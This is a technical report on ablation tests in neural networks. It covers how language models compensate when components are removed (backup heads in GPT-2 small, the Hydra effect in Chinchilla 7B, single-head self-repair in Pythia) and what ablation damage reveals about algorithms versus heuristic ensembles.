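# Self-repair, redundancy and backup circuits in ablation tests of neural network algorithms

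## Ablation tests and what they are meant to show about an algorithm

In an ablation test, a researcher overwrites the output of one part of a trained neural network while the network runs, then compares the result with what the intact network produces. The researcher infers what the part does from what changes, much as a neurologist infers the job of a brain region from what patients lose after an injury to it. Ablation is a standard tool in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their answers. Researchers use it both to find the parts responsible for a behaviour and to check whether an attempt to delete knowledge from a model has worked (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026).

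Some researchers also use ablation damage to infer what kind of procedure a network runs. They take a total failure after the loss of one part as a sign that the network runs a single procedure in which every step is necessary, and a small decline with each removal as a sign that it relies on many loosely related rules. Language models complicate this inference because removing one part often changes what the remaining parts do in a way that offsets the damage. Even without such compensation, the inference can fail, as a few toy networks show.

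### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would continue the text. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities that depend only on the differences between logits, so researchers often report a logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one.

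A much-studied example is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences of this type. The right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and the model gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time. For a single sentence, a logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

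GPT-2 small is a transformer, as most language models are. For each token in the text, a transformer maintains a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The list begins as an encoding of the token and its position. Every layer reads the current list, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Nothing in the architecture erases an earlier contribution; a later part can only cancel it by adding its negative. The final state of the stream is therefore a running sum:

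$$r = e + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

Here $e$ is the starting encoding and each $c_i$ is the output of one component. The model rescales this sum (a step called normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits. If one holds the rescaling factor constant, the logit of any token is also a sum, with one term for each component. A researcher can then ask what happens when a given term is removed.

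Most of the terms come from attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) neurons. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It assigns weights to the current token and the ones before it, and adds a transformed mixture of their contents to the stream at the current position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. An MLP neuron works on one position at a time. It computes a single number, its activation, which is high when the stream contains a certain pattern, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number. Here, "component" means any part that a researcher can intervene on separately, whether a whole layer, a head, a neuron or a direction in activation space (a particular weighted combination of activations).

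### What an ablation measures

Ablating a component means replacing its output with another value during a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output. The trained weights don't change. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on a different input. The choice of method can change the test's result, but all three are meant to remove whatever the component contributed to the network's answer on the input being tested.

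Researchers can measure the resulting loss in two ways. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) illustrates them with an attention head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If a researcher ablates the head and freezes every later component at its value from the intact run, the logit falls by 0.5, which is the head's direct effect. If the later components instead recompute their outputs from the altered stream, the logit falls by only 0.2, which is the total effect. Changes in the later components restored the other 0.3, and Rushing and Nanda call that amount self-repair.

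McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the same two quantities in the notation of causal inference. Let $u$ be the prompt, $Y$ the logit, $Z$ the component's output and $z'$ its replacement. Let $M$ stand for all the other components, whose values in the intact run are $m(u)$. Then

$$\text{total effect} = Y(u \mid do(Z = z')) - Y(u)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(u \mid do(Z = z',\; M = m(u))) - Y(u)$$

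where $do$ marks a value that the researcher sets by hand. In the worked case the total effect is −0.2 and the direct effect is −0.5.

A total effect smaller than the direct effect is surprising, because ablating a component removes what it wrote towards the answer and may also deprive later components of something they needed. When the ablated component is early in the network, nearly all the damage can come through later components, since the early component writes almost nothing towards the answer itself.

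In an ordinary ablation experiment, researchers remove part of a network and score its answers, which measures only the total effect of the removal. Every claim that a network "collapsed" or "degraded gently" describes a total effect.

### One algorithm or many heuristics

Here, a single algorithm means one procedure whose steps the network uses on every input in the task. Column addition, for example, works the same way on any pair of numbers. Wang and colleagues proposed such a procedure for the IOI task: find all the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They then identified groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small that carry out these steps. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before, others steer attention away from "John", and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. A subset of components claimed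 to carry out a behaviour is called a circuit, and theirs has 26 heads.

A heuristic ensemble, by contrast, consists of many narrow rules, each valid for some inputs, whose combined effects produce the answer. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known case, a "bag of heuristics" that Llama3-8B and three other language models use for mental arithmetic. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron activates strongly because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first operand. No single neuron picks out 158, but each rule that applies raises its logit a little, and together they raise it more than the logit of any other number.

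To test whether such rules produce the model's answers, Nikankin and colleagues took the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers and classified 91% of them by the pattern of operands that activated them. They then ablated all the neurons of one rule type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it fell further on prompts that the rule covered than on other prompts. The researchers give two reasons why the loss was only partial. Some rules fail to activate on prompts where they should, and each prompt activates several rule types, so the others still support the right answer when one is ablated.

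Whether a model runs an algorithm or an ensemble of rules matters for predicting its behavior on unfamiliar inputs, even though the two may be equally accurate on familiar ones. An algorithm carries over to any input on which its steps still work, while an ensemble is reliable only on inputs its rules cover. Nikankin and colleagues report that the rules in Llama3-8B do leave errors. They trace these mainly to weak support for the right answer, since the prompts the model got wrong had no shortage of applicable rules.

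### From damage to structure

An ablation test removes parts of a network and measures how its performance changes. This report examines the inference that catastrophic failure indicates a single algorithm, because a procedure cannot finish with a step missing, while gradual decline indicates many heuristics, because losing one rule leaves the rest in place.

In the 1980s connectionists, who were psychologists and computer scientists modelling the mind with networks of simple units, emphasised graceful degradation, the gradual decline of performance as a system is damaged. Brain damage tends to impair a skill in rough proportion to the amount of tissue lost, with no single critical cell, whereas a conventional computer program can fail outright when one instruction is faulty. The connectionists took this as a point in favour of models in which many units share the work, because such models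 should also degrade gradually. The modern inference runs the other way, from gradual decline under ablation to the conclusion that many units share the work. It is valid only if nothing else could produce the same gradual decline.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) used ablation tests to compare two kinds of image classifier in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. In VGG, an older design, each layer receives input only from the layer before it. In a residual network, each block adds its output to a running sum, as in a transformer. Deleting any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting almost any single block from a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks made no noticeable difference, and the error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks at random. They concluded from these results that residual networks behave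 like ensembles.

They explain the result by counting paths. In a residual network the signal can go through each block or skip it, which gives $2^{54}$ paths from input to output. Deleting ten blocks leaves $2^{44}$ of them, about one in a thousand (the paper gives roughly one in a million, apparently in error), and the error rate was still only around 0.2. VGG has a single path at the level of layers, so deleting any layer breaks it.

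This explains well why the two designs differ, but we can infer little from it about what either network computes, because the wiring alone accounts for much of the contrast. A VGG network with a thousand unrelated heuristics in every layer would also fall to chance after losing a layer, because all of the heuristics would lose their input at once. A residual network could in principle run one simple procedure on a few of its blocks and tolerate the loss of most others.

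Ablation studies of memorisation pose an even greater problem for the simple inference. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on data in which they had shuffled some or all of the labels. Shuffled labels have no pattern to learn, so a network can fit them only by memorising. The researchers then zeroed increasing numbers of units in random order and measured training accuracy. The memorising networks lost accuracy markedly faster than networks trained on true labels. A similar difference appeared without shuffling. Among 200 networks with the same design and training data, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

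A network that has memorised thousands of arbitrary labels does not decline the most gently under ablation, although by the simple inference it should, since it is about as far from a single algorithm as a network can get. Morcos and colleagues suggest that arbitrary labels take more information to store than a real pattern does, so the memorising network uses more of its capacity and a random removal is more likely to hit something in use. This result does not show that ensembles of heuristics are fragile, because a memorised label serves one image while a heuristic serves many. It does mean that the slope of an ablation curve depends on how much of the network is in use, which is different from how many procedures it runs.

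### Three toy networks

The problem is easiest to see when the algorithm is known in advance. Suppose three small networks each have perfect accuracy when intact, and a network with a broken procedure never gets the right answer by luck.

Network A is one chain of three steps, all of them necessary. Network B contains two copies of that chain, and either copy is enough to produce the answer. Network C has six rules instead of a chain, and its inputs come in 15 equally common types, one for each possible pair of rules. The network answers an input correctly only if both rules in its pair are intact.

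Now remove one component, a step from A or B or a rule from C.

| Network | Structure | What it runs | Accuracy after one removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One chain of three necessary steps | Single algorithm | 0% |
| B | Two copies of the chain, either sufficient | Single algorithm | 100% |
| C | Six rules, each input type needing two | Heuristic ensemble | 67% |

A fails on everything. B loses one copy and keeps working with the other. In C, each rule belongs to five of the 15 pairs, so losing one rule makes C fail on five input types, and it still handles the other ten, or 67%.

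A and C behave as the inference predicts. B runs the same procedure as A and looks more robust than the heuristic ensemble. An investigator who saw only the accuracy figures, and who took robustness as the mark of many heuristics, would pick B as the clearest case of an ensemble. No component in B has responded to the removal in any way. The inference fails here before compensation has entered the picture. (Removing several components at once can tell B from C, with some care over which ones.)

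B can count as running a single algorithm even though it contains two mechanisms. We identify a network's algorithm to predict how it will treat unfamiliar inputs, and A and B both succeed and fail on the same inputs as the chain. The second copy only protects B against damage.

Training sometimes favors spare copies, contrary to the practical objection that nothing in training would favor them. Dropout, for example, switches off units at random during training, and Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can guard against this by copying the information in one unit to several others. In their experiments, networks trained with dropout lost very little accuracy until the share of ablated units exceeded the share that dropout had switched off. Dropout cannot fully explain robustness, however, because the language model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it and still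 withstood ablation better than the direct effects of its layers would suggest.

Inferring a single algorithm from catastrophic failure is also unreliable. If network C had one more component, which passed the input to all six rules, removing it would bring accuracy to 0%, although C would be as much a heuristic ensemble as before. Real circuits have similar components. In the arithmetic circuit of Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that a very small number of attention heads carry the operands to the position where the heuristic neurons operate. Without those heads, the neurons would not receive the numbers they need to apply their rules.

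C also shows that an average can hide large differences between input types. The 67% figure comes from ten input types that are untouched and five that are lost completely. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* reports a similar pattern in image classifiers, where losing a single unit can matter a good deal for particular classes but makes comparatively little difference to overall accuracy.

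That 2018 paper compared single units with random directions in activation space and found that the units were more specialised towards particular classes.

### Passive redundancy and active self-repair

Redundancy means that a network has several components or pathways, any of which can sustain the behaviour. The redundancy in network B is passive because both copies run on every input, and ablating one does not change what the other does.

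Logits can distinguish redundancy from self-repair when accuracy can't. If each copy in B adds 0.5 to the logit difference between the right answer and its nearest rival, the total is 1.0, and ablating one copy reduces it to 0.5. The right answer is still ahead, so accuracy stays at 100%, but the total effect of the ablation equals its direct effect because nothing has made up for the lost 0.5. If the second copy instead responds to the ablation by raising its own contribution from 0.5 to 0.8, accuracy is again 100%, but the logit difference falls by only 0.2 because self-repair has made up for the other 0.3.

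In an extreme case, the second component contributes nothing until the first is removed. McGrath and colleagues express this with a toy equation, $y = x + f(x,u)$, in which $x$ normally equals the input $u$. The function $f$ is zero when $x = u$ and equals $u$ otherwise. If $x$ is set to zero, $f$ supplies the missing amount and the output does not change. They argue that language models show "not just redundancy but actively self-repairing computations".

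A task score cannot distinguish these cases, and neither can a small total effect unless it is compared with a direct effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives an example using induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it, which helps a model continue repeated text. Mean ablation of the five most strongly inductive heads in each of several models never abolished the capability. It destroyed between 3.6% (in GPT-2-large) and 63.7% of the measured gain. Other heads can therefore sustain the behaviour, but the percentages do not show whether those heads were already doing so at full strength or did more after the ablation.

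To tell whether redundancy is passive, one has to measure the contributions of the surviving components before and after the ablation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) does this for Pythia-410M, a small open language model, removing ten of its retrieval heads one at a time. As more heads were removed, the net response of the backup heads grew, and heads that normally suppress copied tokens did so less and less. Because these contributions changed, the redundancy was more than passive.

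Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components that appear to compensate follow one fixed rule: they oppose a signal in the intact model, and oppose it less when an ablation weakens that signal. The word "active" should therefore not suggest a spare part that detects a fault and switches on.

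## What happens in a language model after a component is removed

Three studies from 2022 to 2024 provide the basic measurements of self-repair in language models. The first removed a small group of attention heads, the second whole layers, and the third single heads. Their models are old by 2026 standards, but people who disagree about the cause of self-repair still start from these results.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

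Wang and colleagues were not looking for compensation. They wanted a complete list of the heads in GPT-2 small that write the answer in the IOI task, and they found those heads with a method they call path patching. It needs two versions of each sentence. One is the ordinary sentence about Mary and John. The other has the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name is the right answer. The procedure for testing one head is as follows:

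1. Run the model on both sentences and save the output of every head.
2. Run the ordinary sentence again, giving the chosen head its output from the three-name sentence and freezing every other head at its original output.
3. Record how much the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" changes, and average the change over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

The other heads cannot react, so the change is close to the head's direct effect, but not exactly equal to it, because the MLPs after the head still recompute their outputs.

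Only a few heads near the end of the network had a large effect. Replacing the output of heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0, the circuit's name movers, made the logit difference fall sharply. (The first number gives the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero.) On average these heads placed 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and the more attention they gave a name, the more they raised its logit. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head would write if it attended only to one name. For all three heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

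Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but lower those names' logits. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they help the model avoid overconfident mistakes.

Most groups in the circuit contained several heads that did similar work, so the researchers checked whether they had missed a name mover. They ablated all three known name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over the three-name sentences. The logit difference dropped by only 5%, or about 0.2 from its starting value of 3.56, even though these heads had the largest positive direct effects on the answer.

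Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found that the direct effects of other heads had changed. Heads that had made small positive contributions were now the main contributors. The negative name movers contributed less against the right answer than before, and head 10.7 now contributed in its favor. Both changes helped the model keep giving the right answer.

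From the heads that supported the answer after the ablation, the researchers set aside those that already had another role in the circuit. They kept the eight whose effect was above 2%, a threshold that they describe as arbitrary, and named them backup name mover heads. The name suggests eight idle copies of the name movers, but the heads behaved quite differently from one another in the intact model:

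| Heads | Behaviour before the ablation |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Much like name movers |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attended equally to both names and copied both |
| 11.2 | Attended more to the first "John" and copied it |
| 9.7 | Attended to the second "John", apparently tracking the subject of the clause |

A head that raises both names equally doesn't change the logit difference, and a head that copies "John" makes the right answer less likely, so at most half of the backups look like spare name movers. Rushing and Nanda later ran the model on more general text and saw backup heads moving names there too. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names. Evidently, the IOI sentences trigger little name moving in these heads while the name movers are intact.

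A head may contribute more after an ablation without being what preserves the answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether backup heads do preserve it. On the paper's prompts, ablating the three name movers reduced the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The researchers then repeated the ablation with the backups frozen at their outputs from the intact model, which prevented the increase. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response was protecting the answer.

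That loss is only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, possibly because components after the backups offset part of the loss. If so, freezing a set of heads understates their effect, much as ablation does.

Gong and colleagues also found that removing more of the name movers increased the backups' response, while a comparison set of random heads hardly changed. The response depended on which heads were missing, not just on how much damage the removal did. To test this, they searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers. They then ranked the remaining heads by how much more each one mattered after a removal. When the name movers were missing, this ranking separated the backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the matched groups were missing, the average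 score was 0.40.

### Whole layers in Chinchilla 7B

Self-repair in one circuit of one small model might have been an isolated case. Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 had become robust to missing parts because it was trained with dropout, which would have limited self-repair to models trained that way.

McGrath and colleagues also found compensation in a model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the right continuation is "baseball", and removed one whole attention layer or MLP layer at a time.

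The method relies on the fact that each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. It takes what one layer added at the last token of the prompt, converts it to logits with the model's final matrix, and reads off the value for the token that the intact model ranked highest. This value is the layer's direct effect, provided the final rescaling factor is fixed at its value from the intact run. Repeating this for every layer shows how the answer builds up through the network.

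The researchers then ablated one layer by replacing its output with the output it gave on a different prompt, and recomputed the profile. Earlier layers can't change, because information only flows forward. The ablated layer's own contribution falls to roughly zero. Any change in later layers is a response to the ablation. The result varied a good deal with the replacement prompt, so they averaged over 15 such prompts.

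In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention part of layer 18, and the attention part of layer 20 contributed substantially more than it had in the intact model, while contributions from the other attention layers barely changed. They named this increase the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, though they concede that the name is not quite accurate because the model usually recovers less than it lost. In the intact model, several late MLP layers lowered the logit of the leading token, cancelling part of what attention had added. This cancellation, called erasure, weakened after the ablation, when there was less to cancel.

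To measure the whole response, they added up the changes in direct effect over all the layers after the ablated one:

$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{l \,\text{after}\, k} \left( DE_l^{\text{ablated}} - DE_l^{\text{intact}} \right)$$

Here $k$ is the ablated layer and $DE_l$ is the direct effect of a later attention or MLP layer $l$. They computed this sum for every layer and every prompt.

The results depended heavily on depth. Ablating an early layer did a lot of damage, but early layers contribute almost nothing directly to the answer, so there was little direct effect to restore. Very late layers have few layers after them to compensate. In the layers between, compensation closely tracked the lost contribution. The relation was tightest at layer 23, where a linear fit between the ablated attention layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance across prompts.

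The 92% figure measures how predictably later layers made up for more on prompts where layer 23 had contributed more. The slope of the line measures what share of the loss they made up for, and it was below one for every layer past layer 13. When a middle layer was ablated, the later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. For example, if an attention layer had added 1.0 to the logit of "baseball", ablating it would have lowered that logit by about 0.3.

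The 92% also combines two responses, later attention layers doing more and later MLP layers erasing less, and the first, which is the Hydra effect in the strict sense, is not the main one. When McGrath and colleagues separated the two, attention played the larger part after ablations early in the network, and the MLPs' share grew with depth. At layer 23, almost all of the response came from the MLPs. The paper attributes the 92% to the Hydra effect in one passage and to both responses in another, and the breakdown by layer supports the second description.

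Because of compensation on this scale, direct and total effects rank the importance of layers differently. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, and the two correlated poorly outside the late layers. A researcher who judged a layer's importance for recalling a fact only by the damage from removing it would underrate layers that contribute a great deal in the intact model.

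The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so dropout is not necessary for it. McGrath and colleagues say this disproves Wang and colleagues' dropout explanation, but dropout might still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small. Testing that would require training the same model with and without dropout, which neither group did. There is no obvious reason for a model trained without dropout to learn to cope with missing layers, because it never loses a layer in normal use.

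Each layer contains many heads, so the experiment's results don't identify which heads responded. Removing all of a layer's heads together is also a drastic change, and the experiment only used prompts that asked for a fact.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda addressed these limits by ablating one attention head at a time on general text. Their main experiment used Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and a million tokens from The Pile, the collection of text on which Pythia was trained. For each head, they measured its direct effect on the correct next token. They then replaced its output with one from unrelated text and measured the change in that token's logit. They define self-repair as the difference between two changes:

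$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

The first term is the measured change in the logit. The second is the change that would have occurred if only the head's own contribution had changed. A head's output on unrelated text usually has little direct effect on the correct token's logit, so $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ is roughly minus the original direct effect. In the paper's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, so the calculation is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

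The table shows different ways the logit could change when the same head is removed, with the head's direct effect held at 0.5. The numbers are made up for illustration, except in the partial case.

| Change in logit | Self-repair | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No repair |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overshoot: the model does better without the head |
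| −0.7 | −0.2 | Further damage: later components do worse |

Rushing and Nanda call the last case downstream breakage rather than negative self-repair. If a head's direct effect was harmful to begin with, the signs reverse and a negative value counts as repair.

For many heads in Pythia-1B, removing the head changed the logit less, on average, than its direct effect would predict. Some of these heads were in the last layer, where no attention or MLP layer follows and only the final rescaling of the residual stream could have compensated. Rushing and Nanda found the same general pattern in GPT-2 small and medium, other Pythia models and Llama-7B. A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so for this comparison they used the 2% of tokens on which each head contributed most. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on those tokens.

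The repair was incomplete on average, so ablating a repaired head still lowered the correct token's logit by a small but noticeable amount. This matches what McGrath and colleagues had found for layers.

Self-repair was much less regular on individual tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads from Pythia-410M over 5,000 tokens each. Heads 20.6 and 22.11 were repaired on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Heads 20.14 and 23.1 showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit, although head 20.14 often had a significant direct effect. Repair ranged from negligible on some tokens to more than the whole direct effect on others, where the model predicted the next token better with the head ablated.

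The researchers had thought that removing single heads might give cleaner results than removing whole layers, because removing a layer disturbs the network more, but the results were no cleaner. They reject any rule that late heads all recover a fixed share of their direct effect, such as 70%, which is also the figure McGrath and colleagues reported for middle layers. That figure may well be accurate as an average for whole layers on factual prompts, but it can't be applied to a particular head on a particular token.

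Self-repair in a model is also hard to summarize as one percentage, because the calculation divides by a head's direct effect, which is close to zero on most tokens. If a head contributes 0.01 to a logit and later changes add 0.1, the repair comes to 1,000%. A few such tokens can dominate an average. When Rushing and Nanda reported percentages, they used only the tokens with the largest direct effects and limited each value to between 0 and 100%. They warn that these choices strongly influence the result.

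Self-repair may not extend to every kind of head. Rushing and Nanda mention, without a systematic test, that induction heads and previous-token heads (which attend to the token just before the current one) did not seem to undergo it. Their measure would miss some cases anyway. It compares the change in a logit with a head's direct contribution to that logit, so it is informative about heads that write answers but much less so about heads that mainly supply information to later heads. If another head took over that role, the direct effects would not reveal it.

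### Newer models and other tasks

Later work has found compensation in more places, usually by less direct measurements. Gong and colleagues looked beyond the name movers to three other groups of heads in the IOI circuit: those that steer attention away from the repeated name, induction heads, and heads that detect duplicate tokens. After ablating a group, they froze one remaining head at its intact output. If performance fell further, that head had been carrying some of the repair:

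$$\text{repair}(u \mid S) = m(\text{ablate } S) - m(\text{ablate } S, \text{ freeze } u)$$

Here $S$ is the ablated group, $u$ is the frozen head and $m$ is the measure of performance. The researchers tested whether the heads that became more important after the ablation were also the ones that contributed most to the repair. The rankings of heads by gain in importance and by contribution to the repair were positively correlated in 11 of 12 tests on new prompts, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In these groups, a head's gain in importance therefore only weakly predicts whether it compensates for the ablation.

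Gong and colleagues also removed some of the induction heads from eight models other than GPT-2, from six architecture families. In all eight, the heads that gained importance accounted for more of the model's behavior after the removal than random heads did. In five, they also accounted for more than the model's next most inductive heads, which is a more demanding comparison. This seems to conflict with Rushing and Nanda's remark that induction heads don't undergo self-repair. The two results may be compatible, because Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, while Gong and colleagues removed groups of heads and tested repeated sequences.

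Ahmad and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from newer models. They studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which come from four different developers. Each model had to judge whether a statement was true or false, and in each model one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers weakened and then reversed the signal in these neurons by moving each neuron's activation towards its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value.

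Ahmad and colleagues then examined 81 later components across the four models. As the signal weakened, 52 of them shifted in favour of the original verdict, offsetting some of the damage. Another 16 shifted against it, and the remaining 13 showed no reliable relation to the signal. The researchers had chosen components whose weights link them to words about truth and falsity, so these proportions do not estimate how common compensation is in a whole model. The same kind of response appeared in the base versions of the models, so instruction training did not create it.

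A study by Patrawala and colleagues found that layers reduce the effect of the layers immediately before them. That would fit the erasure in Chinchilla 7B, where a later layer cancels part of what an earlier one wrote.

The evidence covers several model families but a narrow range of sizes and tasks. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are small compared with the commercial systems of 2026, and none of these results comes from such a system. Most of the experiments score a single next token, such as a name, a fact or a verdict. Ahmad and colleagues say it is an open question how their findings carry over to longer generated text, where an ablation can change early words that every later word depends on.

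The amount of repair can also change with further training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applied Rushing and Nanda's measure to head 9.9, one of the name movers, while fine-tuning a model on the IOI task. Self-repair for that head rose roughly linearly during training, then changed abruptly. The researchers present this as an initial investigation, and one head on one task can't establish a general trend. The result does suggest that a model can become more resistant to ablation on a task as it is fine-tuned on that task, which matters when comparing ablation results from before and after fine-tuning.

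*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports similar compensation in an image model that combines attention with another type of layer. The researchers ablated blocks in pairs and groups, and compared the results with control disturbances of the same size and at the same position, but unrelated to what the block had computed. The controls did not produce the same compensation, so the response depended on what was missing, as with the backups in GPT-2 small, and not just on the size of the disturbance.

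## The view that ablation damage still reveals structure

Researchers who know about self-repair still ablate components and draw conclusions from the damage. Compensation usually restores only part of what an ablation removes, so the most important components may still stand out. An ablation can also hurt performance on some inputs but not others, which can show what the component does even when the average drop is small.

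### Incomplete repair and uneven importance

Rushing and Nanda defend ablation as a way of finding circuits. To decide whether a component belongs in a circuit, a researcher needs to know whether it matters, but not exactly how much. They describe the importance of components as extremely heavy-tailed, meaning that a few matter far more than the rest. If a head contributes a hundred times as much as a typical head and self-repair hides 70% of that contribution, removing it would still do thirty times as much damage as removing a typical head with no self-repair.

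The argument is weaker for components of moderate importance, because self-repair compensates for the loss of some more than others. In the following made-up example, a researcher keeps every head whose removal lowers the correct answer's logit by at least 0.08.

| Head | Direct effect | Share restored by self-repair | Damage from ablation | Kept in the circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 70% | 0.60 | Yes |
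| B | 0.30 | 80% | 0.06 | No |
| C | 0.10 | None | 0.10 | Yes |
| D | 0.02 | None | 0.02 | No |

Head A makes the list despite heavy repair, but the researcher keeps head C and drops head B, even though B contributes three times as much as C. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge this problem with borderline components. They also warn that repair can fully compensate for an ablation, or even overcompensate, on narrow sets of prompts. Repair is nearly complete on the IOI task, so a search that relied on ablation damage alone could easily miss the three name movers in GPT-2 small.

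The true-or-false task that Ahmad and colleagues studied supports the argument better. In Llama-3-8B, reversing the signal in a single neuron cut the model's preference for the correct verdict, summed over the true and false versions of a statement, from 7.78 to 3.67. Every later component was free to respond, and several were offsetting the change. Removing the signal would probably do less damage than reversing it. Still, one or two neurons among hundreds of thousands stood out clearly while other components were compensating.

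Researchers can't tell from the size of the damage whether such a component is a step in a single algorithm or a bottleneck that feeds many heuristics, so they have looked at which inputs the ablated model gets wrong.

### Finding the rules in Llama3-8B

Nikankin and colleagues carried out a detailed study of this kind on mental arithmetic. They first looked for the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for the task. While the model processed a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", they replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They scored each replacement as follows:

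$$E(r, r') = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r') - P(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r) - P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the right answer (158), $r'$ is the answer to the other prompt (38), and $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after the replacement. The score is high if the replacement makes 158 less likely or 38 more likely.

Most MLP layers had an effect, but very few attention heads did. When the researchers mean-ablated everything outside the circuit they had found, the circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the right answer. They also trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the model's internal state. These were accurate only at the last position in the prompt and from layer 16 onwards, so the researchers searched for rules mainly in the MLPs in those layers.

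Next, they scored individual neurons in the same way, separately for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The top 200 neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to do the arithmetic. To decide whether a neuron followed a particular rule, the researchers used this procedure:

1. Record the neuron's activation on every pair of operands from 0 to 300.
2. If the rule concerns the result, multiply each activation by the weight that the neuron's output gives to the right answer.
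3. List the $k$ prompts with the highest values, where $k$ is the number of prompts that the rule covers.
4. Assign the neuron to the rule if the rule covers at least 60% of the prompts on the list.

The candidate rules included ranges of numbers, remainders (such as a result divisible by 8), patterns of digits, and identical operands. Division also had rules that favoured a small set of unrelated results. A neuron could match several rules.

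The finding that 91% of the top neurons matched at least one rule is weaker evidence than it looks, because neurons can reach the 60% threshold much more easily on broad rules. About half of all prompts have an even first operand, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would still match that rule at around 50%. For subtraction results between 150 and 180, the chance level is only about 9%. Each neuron also had many candidate rules to match, and the researchers set the threshold by judging false matches by hand. The ablations test whether the model uses these rules.

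### Removing rules by type and by prompt

In the first ablation experiment, Nikankin and colleagues removed one type of rule at a time. For each rule, they chose 100 prompts that it covered and 100 that it did not, all of which the model had answered correctly, and set every neuron assigned to the rule to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%. The exact loss is slightly uncertain because accuracy on these prompts should start at 100%, and 95% is the model's accuracy on arithmetic prompts in general. For most rules, the loss was larger on the prompts that the rule covered.

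In the second experiment, the researchers used the prompt to decide which neurons to ablate. For "226 − 68 =", the applicable rules include those for an even first operand and for a result between 150 and 180. The researchers ablated the neurons that best matched the applicable rules, up to a set number, and checked whether the answer changed. For comparison, they ablated the same number of neurons chosen at random from rules that did not apply. Ablating the matching neurons reduced accuracy much more than ablating the random ones in all four models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J).

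They repeated the second experiment on versions of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in training, using 50 correctly answered prompts for each operation. Ablating 25 neurons per layer from the applicable rules brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. Ablating random sets of heuristic neurons reduced accuracy much less.

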